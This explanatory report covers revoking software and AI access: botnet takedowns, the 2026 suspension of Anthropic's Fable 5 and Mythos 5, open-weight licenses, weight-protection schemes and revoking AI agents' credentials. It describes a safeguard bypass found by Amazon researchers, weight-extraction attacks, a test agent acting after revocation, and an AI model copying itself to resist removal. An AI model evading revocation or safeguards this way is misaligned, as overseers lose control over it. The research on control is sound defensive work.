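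CyberScoop describes the Sality botnet as irrecoverable, but *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) is more cautious. The operator is still at large, and it isn't clear whether the takedown will prevent an attempt to rebuild.

An operation against the Gootloader malware in November 2026 also left owners to clean most of the infected computers. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). With court authorization, investigators removed it from over 100 servers, including hacked websites, and Shadowserver again helped notify victims.

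### Changing a stranger's computer

The British courts that convicted Goulden and Whitaker treated it as a crime to disable software on somebody else's computer without the owner's consent. In a takedown, a court order replaces that consent.

The government obtained the Coreflood order in a civil suit against 13 unnamed operators, under federal law that lets it ask a judge to stop an ongoing fraud or illegal interception of communications. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Preliminary Injunction* (2011) forbade the operators to run Coreflood on other people's computers and ordered US marshals to enforce this through the substitute server. Prosecutors later used the same powers against the GameOver Zeus and Dridex botnets, according to a filing by the U.S. Department of Justice. Companies can sue too, as Google did in 2025 against the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet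 of over ten million devices, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Preliminary Injunction Order*.

Sending commands to a private computer might also count as a search or seizure, for which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution normally requires a warrant. The Coreflood judge held that a warrant was impracticable. She found that the government was protecting the public as well as enforcing the law, and that the intrusion was minimal and reasonable. As in the DigiCert case, the judge heard only one side, because none of the operators appeared in court and the owners of the infected computers were not parties.

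Prosecutors later began asking for warrants as well. In the case against the Kelihos botnet, the U.S. Department of Justice requested one "in an abundance of caution", in case a judge decided that its measures amounted to a search. Such warrants had recently become easier to get. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure had generally limited a judge to searches within one of the 94 federal court districts, although a botnet could have victims in all of them. Since December 2016, a single judge has been able to authorize remote searches of hacked computers in five or more districts. Officers have at most 14 days to carry out such a warrant, which is probably why the FBI needed nine of them for PlugX.

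Critics objected to these powers from the start. In 2011 Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that nobody could be sure what a command would do on other people's computers, and that it might break an important one. In 2016 Senator Ron Wyden tried to block the change to Rule 41, arguing that it would let one judge authorize the government to hack thousands of victims' computers. The Justice Department replied that the change affected only which judge could issue a warrant, not what a search could involve.

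The government also responded by keeping its actions narrow. The Coreflood order covered only computers that appeared to be in the United States. It barred officials from storing or reading anything the computers sent except the internet address, the network port and the time of the connection. Owners could opt out and keep Coreflood running, though opting out is of little use to people who don't know their computer is infected. Rule 41 requires officers to make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, which for PlugX meant sending notices through internet providers. An owner may therefore not learn of the deletion until afterward.

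Takedowns so far only partly ease Palmer's worry. Investigators have used the malware's own commands and tested them first, and the Coreflood victims reported no problems. But owners who never knew about an infection are unlikely to connect a later fault with the malware's removal.

An American warrant doesn't authorize the FBI to alter computers in other countries, so in the Coreflood case the FBI gave the addresses of foreign victims to police in their countries. In its Emotet affidavit, the FBI stressed that foreign officers, not its own agents, had replaced the file on the overseas server. Prosecutors apparently saw a legal difference between altering American computers and letting foreign police put a file where those computers would download it. WaterISAC noted some uncertainty about whether the April removal covered US computers.

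Botnets are an easier case than an AI model whose license has ended. Hardly anyone wants to keep Coreflood, so removing it helps the person whose computer the government alters. A company that keeps running a model after its license is revoked wants its copy and would probably resist removal. The 2016 change to Rule 41 wouldn't help much against such a company, because the multi-district provision for botnets applies to computers that somebody has damaged without authorization. That provision might apply if an AI model had broken into the computers and copied itself there.

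### Why the malware could not fight back

In each of these operations, investigators used something the malware's developers had built. Coreflood and PlugX had commands that anyone controlling the right address could send, and Emotet had an update system that police could take over. Sality had a list of peers that it didn't check properly. Without such a feature or flaw, a court order would have given investigators permission to delete the malware but no way to do it remotely.

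The malware also did not adapt by itself. When defenders blocked the 250 domains a day that Conficker generated, its operators had to write a version that generated 50,000 and get it onto the infected machines. Once investigators had cut off the operators, the installed copies stayed as they were. Antivirus companies could catch up with Coreflood, and CrowdStrike could study Sality's communication system while it stayed the same.

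An AI model that copied itself might have no central server and might be able to change its own code or find new ways to communicate. Investigators could then have to depend on owners, internet providers and cloud companies to find the copies one machine at a time. That approach removed about a third of Conficker infections a year, and Conficker had stopped changing years earlier.

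## AI models: withdrawing a hosted model and withdrawing a downloadable one

Nobody had a list of the computers that Conficker had infected, but the US government had to write only to Anthropic to withdraw two of its AI models from all their users. Anthropic received the letter on a Friday afternoon in June 2026, disagreed with it, and announced that evening that it had suspended access to both models.

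Anthropic could withdraw these models because they were hosted and customers never had the weights. A developer that has published a model's weights can delete its own copy and ask everyone else to delete theirs, but it cannot force them to.

### The letter of June 12

Three days after Anthropic released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company, in confidence, that certain exports now need a license. Commerce can send one quickly because other departments don't have to agree. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that this letter had gone out without an interagency review and that none was required.

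Anthropic had been serving foreign customers without a license, and Commerce's letter created the requirement for one. Strictly speaking, then, Commerce did not revoke a license, but the effect was much the same because Anthropic could no longer lawfully do something it had been free to do that morning.

Commerce gave two legal grounds for the letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a 2018 statute that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation covering exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the letter applied to every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using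 these grounds so broadly.

It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Fable's users received no technology in this sense, because they sent prompts and got answers but never saw the weights or source code. The rules on deemed exports even exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although an expert can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from it.

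The Commerce Department concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The department's best counterargument may be that distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities without the weights leaving their server. In distillation, a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

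### How quickly access ended

The announcements give a rough timetable. Anthropic's statement records when the letter arrived, and IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves the company's notice to customers. Amazon also sold access to the models through its cloud service, and Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) gives the time of Amazon's notice. Notion, which makes note and document software, had built Fable 5 into its product.

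| Eastern Time, June 12 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the letter |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic tells customers that it has suspended access |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon tells customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 11:04 pm | Notion says it has disabled Fable 5 in its product |

These are the times of the notices, so customers may have lost access somewhat earlier or later. Anthropic's shutdown took about three and a half hours and required nothing from its customers. DigiCert had taken almost five days because it waited for its customers to replace their certificates.

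Anthropic couldn't withdraw the models alone, because cloud companies also sold them. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces Amazon's notice, which covered all users in all regions. A few large companies with contracts and reputations to protect are much easier to coordinate than thousands of strangers who have each downloaded a model.

The shutdown was fast, but it cut off Americans as well as the foreign nationals the government wanted to keep from using the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". A provider that had checked its customers' nationality in advance could have cut off fewer of them, but it would have had to collect identity documents from a great many people who had no plans to do anything dangerous.

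### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models kept running, so many customers had a fallback. According to Pingoru's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026), Notion switched its customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Those agents kept working after losing permission to use Fable 5, so withdrawing a model doesn't necessarily stop the agents that use it.

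Legion, a company that makes software for trial lawyers, sued the US government on June 23. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that some of Legion's software developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion said it had lost "the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously" and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential".

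Legion was asking a court to block the government's directive, so it had good reason to describe its losses in the strongest terms. Fable 5 had been generally available for only three days, so Legion can't have depended on it for long. Its better argument was that in a field that moves this fast, a company without the best model may fall behind rivals that find an adequate substitute sooner.

### How the models came back

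On June 26 Commerce sent a second letter, which let approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the letter, which dropped the license requirement for "entities identified in Annex A to this letter". Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

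The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In their tests, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable new models, along with computing power to test them.

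A company that withdraws a hosted model can bring it back with different safeguards, and every customer gets the new version at once. Microsoft could not have done this for the copies of WizardLM 2 that people had already downloaded.

Anthropic called the original order a misunderstanding. The company tested several less capable models and reported that they could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in this result. Kessler told the committee that Commerce had relied on its own evaluation of the risks, but the department has not published one.

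### A voluntary framework with an export threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that seems to rule out licensing of AI models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government.

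The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer limits only what that section authorizes, and a later clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. Commerce based its letter on export law, so the letter didn't contradict the wording of the order, though it may have gone against the spirit.

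OpenAI soon had a similar experience. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch but the government had requested a limited one instead. The administration reportedly approved a broad release on July 8. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these events turned the voluntary framework into a licensing system in practice. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that regularly criticizes the administration, and OpenAI agreed to the request. But Kessler supported part of the argument when he told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path.

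The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes a lawsuit that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed to get information about the framework. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer that hasn't seen the rules can't know what would make it lose the government's approval, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats competitors alike.

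### What the shutdown did not reach

The June shutdown is good evidence that a government can end the authorized use of a hosted model within hours, even without a settled legal basis, if the company obeys. It doesn't show what happens when a company refuses, because Anthropic objected but complied. It also doesn't show whether revocation works against copies, because customers had none.

Customers kept the answers they had already received. If anyone had saved enough of Fable 5's answers in those three days, they could have used them to train another model, and the letter would not have affected that model. Three days is a short time to collect that many answers, but most hosted models stay online for many months.

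Similar abilities were available elsewhere. When the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated multi-step cyberattack, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished two of its ten attempts and Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, finished three. With so few attempts, that difference means little. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cites these results and adds that the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released two downloadable models, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, at about the time of the shutdown. The article doesn't claim that they matched Mythos, but Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced the behavior in the Amazon report in Anthropic's tests. A letter to Anthropic could stop Fable 5 from doing this but had no effect on a copy of Kimi on someone's own server.

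### What an open-weight license can compel

Meta's license for its Llama models has the clearest termination clause. Meta may terminate the agreement if the user breaks any of its terms, and the user must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". No court has ordered the deletion at that point, so if the user ignores the clause, Meta has to find out and sue. It might have to rely on contract alone, because it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights.

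The clause also applies only to users who break the terms. If Meta later discovered that one of its models was unusually good at helping people make weapons, it couldn't use the clause to recall that model from a hospital that had followed the terms.

The OpenRAIL license released with the image generator Stable Diffusion allows free use except for a list of harmful purposes. It reserves the licensor's right to restrict violating uses "remotely or otherwise", and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the weights have no connection to the licensor, so the licensor can't use this right in practice unless the program that runs them checks with a server. Users could choose from many programs to run Stable Diffusion, or write their own.

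Apache 2.0 and MIT, two permissive licenses written for ordinary software, give the licensor almost no way to revoke them. Apache's copyright license is expressly irrevocable, though users can lose the accompanying patent license if they sue over patents. The MIT license has no termination clause.

| License | What can end it | What the user must then do | Remote control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | A breach of its terms | Stop using the model and delete it | None |
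| OpenRAIL, as used for Stable Diffusion | No general termination clause | Avoid the listed harmful uses throughout | Reserved in the text, absent from the file |
| Apache 2.0 | Patent lawsuits end the patent license | Nothing in the usual case | None |
| MIT | No termination clause | Nothing | None |

A government order could go beyond these terms, but the June letter would be a poor template. Harvard Law Review points out that US export regulations generally don't cover software that its publisher has already made widely available. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court decisions may also make any other kind of federal rule hard to establish. Khawam is more hopeful and argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Companies that rent out computing power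 are an obvious chokepoint, since a large model needs expensive hardware even when its weights are free. European regulators have an explicit power to order recalls, but somebody must still be able to carry out the order.

### Two deleted models that are still in use

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is probably the best-known model that its publisher has removed. The New York company Runway put it on Hugging Face in October 2022, and it became the basis for thousands of altered versions. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection its training images came from, contained links to images of child sexual abuse. He recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on version 1.5 where feasible, unless they had safety measures.

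Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, with little explanation. Programs that downloaded the model from Runway's page on demand began to fail. Their developers could fix them by changing one line to point to a new Hugging Face page, where other users had uploaded the same files. Copies also remained on other websites and on the computers of people who had downloaded the model over the previous two years.

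The deletion disabled programs that downloaded the model from Runway's page, much as shutting down a license server would, but only until someone changed the download address. It didn't revoke anyone's license. OpenRAIL lets users share the model if they also pass on the license's restrictions, so the people who made the mirror probably had permission to make it.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2 only a few hours after putting it online, but it had released the model under Apache 2.0, so anyone who had downloaded it could lawfully publish it again. Companies that sell access to models later offered the largest version to their customers.

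Besides deleting a withdrawn model's page, a hosting website could find and block every exact copy on its site by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and Hugging Face publishes one for each large file. But changing a single number in a model's weights changes the hash, and users routinely compress models to fit smaller computers or train them further on their own data. Any of these changes would defeat the block, even if the user wasn't trying to evade it.

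Surviving copies of a withdrawn downloadable model are hard to count. A search by name misses renamed models, a search by hash misses altered ones, and neither finds a file on a private disk. The number of copies found on public websites is therefore a minimum, and removing them all may still leave most copies in existence.

### Weights on a customer's own machines

Some developers sell weights to customers who want to run a model in their own data center, for example because the law forbids them to send patient records elsewhere. These developers know their customers and have a contract with each. If they revoke a license, they can demand that the customer delete the weights, and they can sue. Broadcom is in roughly the same position with VMware customers.

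A leak can put a restricted model in the same position as an open-weight one. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models, and he publicly asked the uploader to consider crediting Mistral. The copy carried a watermark that could help trace the leak. Mistral could perhaps have punished the customer, but other people already had the file.

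Developers who want to be able to revoke a downloadable model usually encrypt its weights. The customer's machine has to get the key from a server each time it starts the model, so the developer can revoke the license by refusing to send the key. But the machine has to decrypt the weights to use them, and its owner can then copy them from memory. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, studied 1,468 phone apps that contained machine learning models. They found that 41% of the apps didn't protect their models at all, and they extracted the models from 66% of the apps that did, without sophisticated methods.

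Confidential computing prevents even the machine's owner from reading the model's weights in the ordinary way. The processor keeps the memory encrypted and signs a statement of which software it is running. The developer's server releases the key to the weights only if that software is an approved version that won't reveal them. The developer can revoke the license by withholding the key the next time the software starts, or sooner if the software has to renew a lease.

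The customer still has the machine, though, and can attach equipment to it. In October 2025 university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors that let them forge the signed statements. Intel and AMD don't design these protections to withstand this kind of physical attack. A bank under contract is unlikely to try one, but someone who plans to keep a revoked model might.

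Researchers have also tried to make stolen weights useless without a particular chip. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) describes a way to make a neural network's calculations depend on a secret key stored in the chip. A neural network repeatedly adds up weighted inputs and passes each sum through a simple function, which often turns negative numbers into zero. The key flips the sign of some of these sums before they reach the function. A sum of 2 stays 2 if the key leaves it alone, but becomes −2 and then 0 if the key flips it. The developer trains the model with the flips in place, so the weights give poor answers on a chip without the key.

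This binds a model to a device but doesn't make its license revocable. A customer who keeps the chip can keep running the model, as with a dongle that has no time limit. A thief who has suitable data may be able to retrain the weights to work without the key, though this would take some work.

A split model gives the developer more control. Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, divide the large tables of weights, called matrices, into two parts:

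W = W₁ + W₂

W₁ is small but holds most of the important information, and it stays on a secure machine. W₂ is much larger and can run on the customer's hardware. For an input x, the secure machine calculates W₁x, the customer's machine calculates W₂x, and the two results add up to Wx. If the developer runs the secure machine, it can revoke the license by ceasing to calculate W₁x. The customer would then have only W₂, which can't give good answers by itself.

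The scheme needs further protection, because a customer who could see both x and W₁x might work out W₁. If x is a list of 4,096 numbers, 4,096 sufficiently different inputs and their results would be enough to calculate every number in the hidden part. The scheme therefore has to disguise the values that pass between the machines, which takes extra computing. The developer is also, in effect, hosting a small but essential piece of the model, so the customer needs a fast, constant connection to the developer and loses some of the benefit of running the model at home.

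### Whether openness is worth the loss of control

Supporters of open weights don't generally dispute that a release is irreversible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the inability to withdraw access among the features that distinguish open models. It also describes the benefits: more people can study a model, adapt it to a neglected language or purpose, and run it without sending private data to anyone. Power over the technology is also less concentrated in a few companies.

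Some of these benefits exist because nobody can withdraw the model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a hosted model for programming that about a hundred research papers had used. Nobody could have repeated those experiments without it. OpenAI then let researchers keep their access, but it could have refused. Researchers who use a downloaded model can repeat their work without anyone's permission.

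Kapoor and colleagues asked how much risk an open model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines, and found too little evidence to say. If a dozen similar models are already available, being able to recall one more is worth little. Anthropic defended Fable 5, a closed model, with much the same reasoning, pointing out that others could find the same vulnerabilities.

Comparing a model with existing tools is less reassuring when the model is more capable than they are. The first open model with a dangerous new ability adds a great deal of risk, and its developer may not discover the ability until after the release. The people harmed may have had no say in the decision to release it and no share of the benefits. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that the risks of opening some highly capable models may outweigh the benefits.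 They suggested that developers could get many of the benefits by other means, such as giving outside researchers special access or releasing a model in stages.

Staged release seems the better policy for a frontier model. A developer can offer the model as a hosted service for some months, see what people manage to do with it, and publish the weights later if nothing alarming turns up. Users miss some of the benefits during the delay, but publishing the weights first permanently gives up the chance to withdraw the model. This argument is much weaker for a model that is much less capable than others anyone can already download.

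The June shutdown may have made developers and customers less willing to wait. Lawfare reported that it damaged trust among users around the world, and that the American defense contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". The Japanese AI lab Sakana advertised its new model as free of the risk of export controls. Both companies had a commercial interest in saying this, but a business that lost a model overnight has a sensible reason to prefer one that no government can withdraw, and each further withdrawal of a hosted model adds to that reason.

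## AI agents: withdrawing credentials and delegated authority

An agent built on a downloaded model usually needs other people's services to send an email, place an order or pay a bill. Whoever issues its credentials therefore has some control over the agent, even if nobody can take back the weights.

### What an agent holds

An API key is a long string that a program sends with each request to an online service. The service can revoke the key with one change to its own records. If several programs share the key, they all lose access.

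An OAuth token usually gives narrower access. OAuth is a standard that lets an app read someone's calendar, for example, without learning their password. An authorization server, run by the calendar company or a firm it trusts, issues the app an access token. The app often also gets a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens, so revoking only the access token may not cut off the app for long.

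An agent may also have payment authority, such as a card number or permission to spend up to a limit. The bank can refuse the next payment, but recovering an earlier one takes a refund or a dispute. If the agent uses an account, closing it shuts out both the agent and the account's owner. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that a user should be able to end an agent's authority and keep the account, and that revocation should also stop automated actions still waiting to run.

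An agent needs its own credential so that its access can be revoked without affecting its user's. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, compare a shared password to a secret code for a nightclub. If you tell a friend your code, you can't shut the friend out without changing the code for yourself, and the club can't tell which of you came in.

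### An order for twelve ovens

Imagine a restaurant chain whose purchasing agent has a token for buying kitchen equipment. The agent delegates to a pricing agent, which collects quotes, and an ordering agent, which places orders. Each has its own token. At 2:55 pm the ordering agent submits an order for twelve ovens, which the supplier's computer queues for processing at 4:00. At 3:00 the chain notices that the purchasing agent is behaving strangely and revokes that agent's token.

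*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes authority as passing from a human user to the company operating the agent, then to a main agent, its sub-agents and the services they call. Revoking a token in the middle of this chain doesn't automatically affect everything below it.

| | After 3:00 pm | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
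| Purchasing agent's requests | Fail at each service that has learned of the revocation | The issuer has already acted |
| Pricing agent's requests | Continue until its own token expires | The issuer, by revoking that token too |
| New orders from the ordering agent | Continue until its own token expires | The issuer, or any supplier that refuses them |
| The twelve ovens | The supplier processes the order at 4:00 | The supplier |
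| Payment for the ovens | Goes through if the chain's card still works | The chain or its bank |
| The three agents' programs | Keep running | Whoever controls the computers or hosts the model |

The standard way to revoke an OAuth token is RFC 7009, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2013. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) describes its shortcomings for AI agents. RFC 7009 revokes one token at a time and leaves the tokens of sub-agents valid. The server's success message doesn't report what the revocation achieved, and there is no standard way to notify the services that accept the token. Chen and Su propose a command that revokes an agent and all its sub-agents together and returns the number of tokens revoked.

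The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit and that is valid for at most six months. This version was set to expire on October 29, 2026, and its security section was still empty. Other IETF proposals for revoking agents' permissions are also drafts, so a company can't assume that its suppliers support any of them.

### Which sub-agents should lose their permission

Revoking every sub-agent under the purchasing agent would be simple, but it could wrongly stop work unrelated to the problem in purchasing. For example, the chain's maintenance agent might also use the pricing agent to find spare parts.

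Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, draw the delegations as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it has authorized. An agent has permission if at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point. When someone revokes a single delegation e, the agents that should lose their permission are

T(e) = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents with such a path in graph G. If the chain revokes only the arrow from purchasing to pricing, T is empty, because the path through maintenance remains. If it later revokes an arrow on that path too, the pricing agent loses its permission. A program that handles both revocations at once has to remove both arrows before it recalculates. If it checks each arrow while the other is still in place, it finds another path both times, and the pricing agent keeps its permission. In random graphs, this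 shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

The opposite mistake happens when delegation crosses between organizations. Suppose the ordering agent has authorized an agent at a delivery company. If the restaurant chain searches only its own records, it will miss the delivery agent, even though that agent's permission depended entirely on the chain.

Liu, Yu and Jiang tested these rules on 25 agent workflow setups they built with LangGraph, a common programming framework. In 13 of them, at least one agent had more than one source of permission. Across 1,960 revocations, cutting off the whole branch gave the right result only 35.7% of the time. Revoking only within one organization was right 49% of the time, and it missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed a boundary. VERA was right every time, but the researchers used its rule to define the right answer, so evidence from other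 people's software is more useful. Among 47 graphs from 28 outside LangGraph applications, 31 had an agent with several parents.

VERA gives each service signed evidence, so the service can check who has lost permission without asking a central server. This check took about half a second for 2,000 agents. VERA assumes that organizations don't sign contradictory records. It also assumes that one valid path is enough to authorize an action, so a payment that needs two managers' approval would require a different rule. Most importantly, VERA doesn't deliver revocations, and its guarantee covers only those that the service has already received.

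### A revocation that arrived and did nothing

Many companies put gateways between their agents and their tools. A gateway checks an agent's permission and often stores the result to avoid contacting the issuer every time. After a revocation, somebody has to clear the stored result from every gateway.

Liu, Yu and Zhang divided this process into six stages in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026). They built a system of eight gateways on rented Amazon servers, with two receivers that each passed revocations on to four gateways. Then they blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways, revoked a permission and sent 225 requests that the gateways should have refused.

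| Stage | What has happened | Result with the blocked connection |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Yes |
| C1 | The message is in the queue | Yes |
| C2 | The receivers have acknowledged it | Yes |
| C3 | The receivers have stored it | Yes |
| C4 | Every gateway is enforcing it | No, four gateways were not |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect | No, 112 of 225 did |

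The result was the same in all 30 rounds and when the researchers repeated the experiment on a new set of servers. Once they restored the connection, the gateways refused every request. The figure of 112 doesn't estimate how often revocation fails in practice, because the blocked receiver served half the gateways and the researchers had assigned 112 requests to those gateways. The experiment shows that an issuer looking only at stages C0 to C3 can't tell a working revocation from a failed one, because the records are identical in both cases.

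In a test with a live agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, the researchers revoked the agent's permission after its first action in each task. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more attempts over 20 runs, all of which failed. When the revocation reached the receiver but went no further, the agent made 344 more calls, which changed files or databases 145 times. The agent completed only 4 of 60 tasks, so a more capable one might have taken more or fewer actions in the same time.

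Chen and Su's proposed success message would have the same weakness. An issuer could truthfully report that it had revoked 15 tokens while several gateways went on accepting them. Liu, Yu and Zhang want whoever writes a completion report to name the gateways it covers, collect a receipt from each and check separately whether any forbidden action took effect. Even then, the report covers only those gateways during a fixed period.

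### When all the work has stopped

Even perfectly revoking all three tokens would not cancel the order for twelve ovens, because the supplier accepted it at 2:55 and may not check the token again. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) try to establish when a revoked permission can no longer cause new effects.

The method starts with a "cut". The issuer marks the permission as ended and stops creating or extending credentials under it. Each service then installs a "fence", a check at the last point where it can still refuse an action. If the oven supplier installs its fence at 3:30, its computer will reject the order at 4:00. If the supplier had already committed to the order at 3:20, the order stands, but the supplier must issue a receipt so the chain knows what it has to cancel or pay for.

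Messages between services make it harder to tell when everything has stopped. The supplier might check its queue just after sending the order to a warehouse, while the warehouse checks its own queue just before the order arrives. Both would truthfully report an empty queue. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message a unique number and require three lists to match:

messages sent = messages listed at the cut = messages with a final outcome

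A message has a final outcome once the receiving service has accepted it, rejected it at the fence or let it expire. If the service accepted the message, it must also account for the work that followed. The verdict is "quiescent" only when the lists match, every service has a fence and every earlier commitment has a receipt. Known unfinished work makes the verdict "not quiescent", and missing evidence makes it "indeterminate", no matter how much time has passed.

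The pricing agent can keep working for maintenance, but only after an explicit switch to maintenance's permission. Otherwise, it could finish the purchasing agent's job under someone else's authority.

Zhu and Wang tested the method with a program that acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway. With cancellation alone, the action went through in both trials. It also went through with a cut but no fence. With both a cut and a fence, the service rejected the action in both trials. It also rejected the action after a restart and when a program was working from outdated information. All 17 scenarios ended as the researchers had predicted.

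A few scripted cases, run on a local computer with no real supplier or bank, support the claim that the fence, and no earlier step, stops a late action. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the issuer has a complete list of the services that could act on the permission, and that each service has a working fence. Two common standards for agents, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let a program ask to cancel a task but don't guarantee that all the underlying work stops.

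### Credentials with a heartbeat

A heartbeat credential authorizes an agent for a very short time, so the issuer must keep renewing it, often every few seconds or minutes. If the issuer stops, gateways that check the expiry time will refuse the agent even if they have not received a revocation notice.

Liu and colleagues give a formula in the VERA paper for the number of actions an agent might still take after a revocation:

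late actions = actions per second × (credential lifetime + delivery delay)

An agent that makes two requests a second could make 7,220 more after revocation if its token lasts one hour and there is a ten-second delay. A 30-second heartbeat would reduce that to 80, but an issuer outage of more than 30 seconds would also stop every honest agent.

Saurabh Deochake proposed heartbeat credentials for large groups of AI agents in 2026. According to Liu and colleagues, his evaluation combined expiring heartbeats with other ways of spreading a revocation and examined the tool calls that agents made afterward. Zhu and Wang accept that heartbeats usefully limit how long an agent keeps its authority after losing contact with its controller. But a heartbeat can't recall an order that a supplier has already accepted, so agents would still need other safeguards.

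### Forks, replacements and rollbacks

Copying an agent can multiply its authority. Suppose an agent may spend $100 and its operator starts two modified versions, each with the original's permissions. Each stays within its limit, but together they can spend $200. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose keeping the budget in a ledger that the agents can't change. A service called a broker checks the ledger before allowing any protected action.

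When an agent forks into several versions, the ledger deactivates the original and divides what remains of its budget among them. At every moment,

money already spent + money left to all active versions ≤ original grant

If the original has used 25 of its 100 units, two successors might split the remaining 75 into 40 and 35. When a new version replaces an old one, the ledger deactivates the old version and activates the new one in a single step, so a crash halfway through can't leave both with authority. Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't restore its budget, because the ledger treats the restored software as a new version even if the code is identical.

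Each version's record lists all its ancestors. To revoke a whole family, the issuer adds one ancestor to a list of revoked versions, and the broker refuses any version descended from it. A copy that has been offline for a month needs no notice, because the broker will refuse its next protected action. The broker must check the current ledger before allowing each protected action, and refuse the action if it can't.

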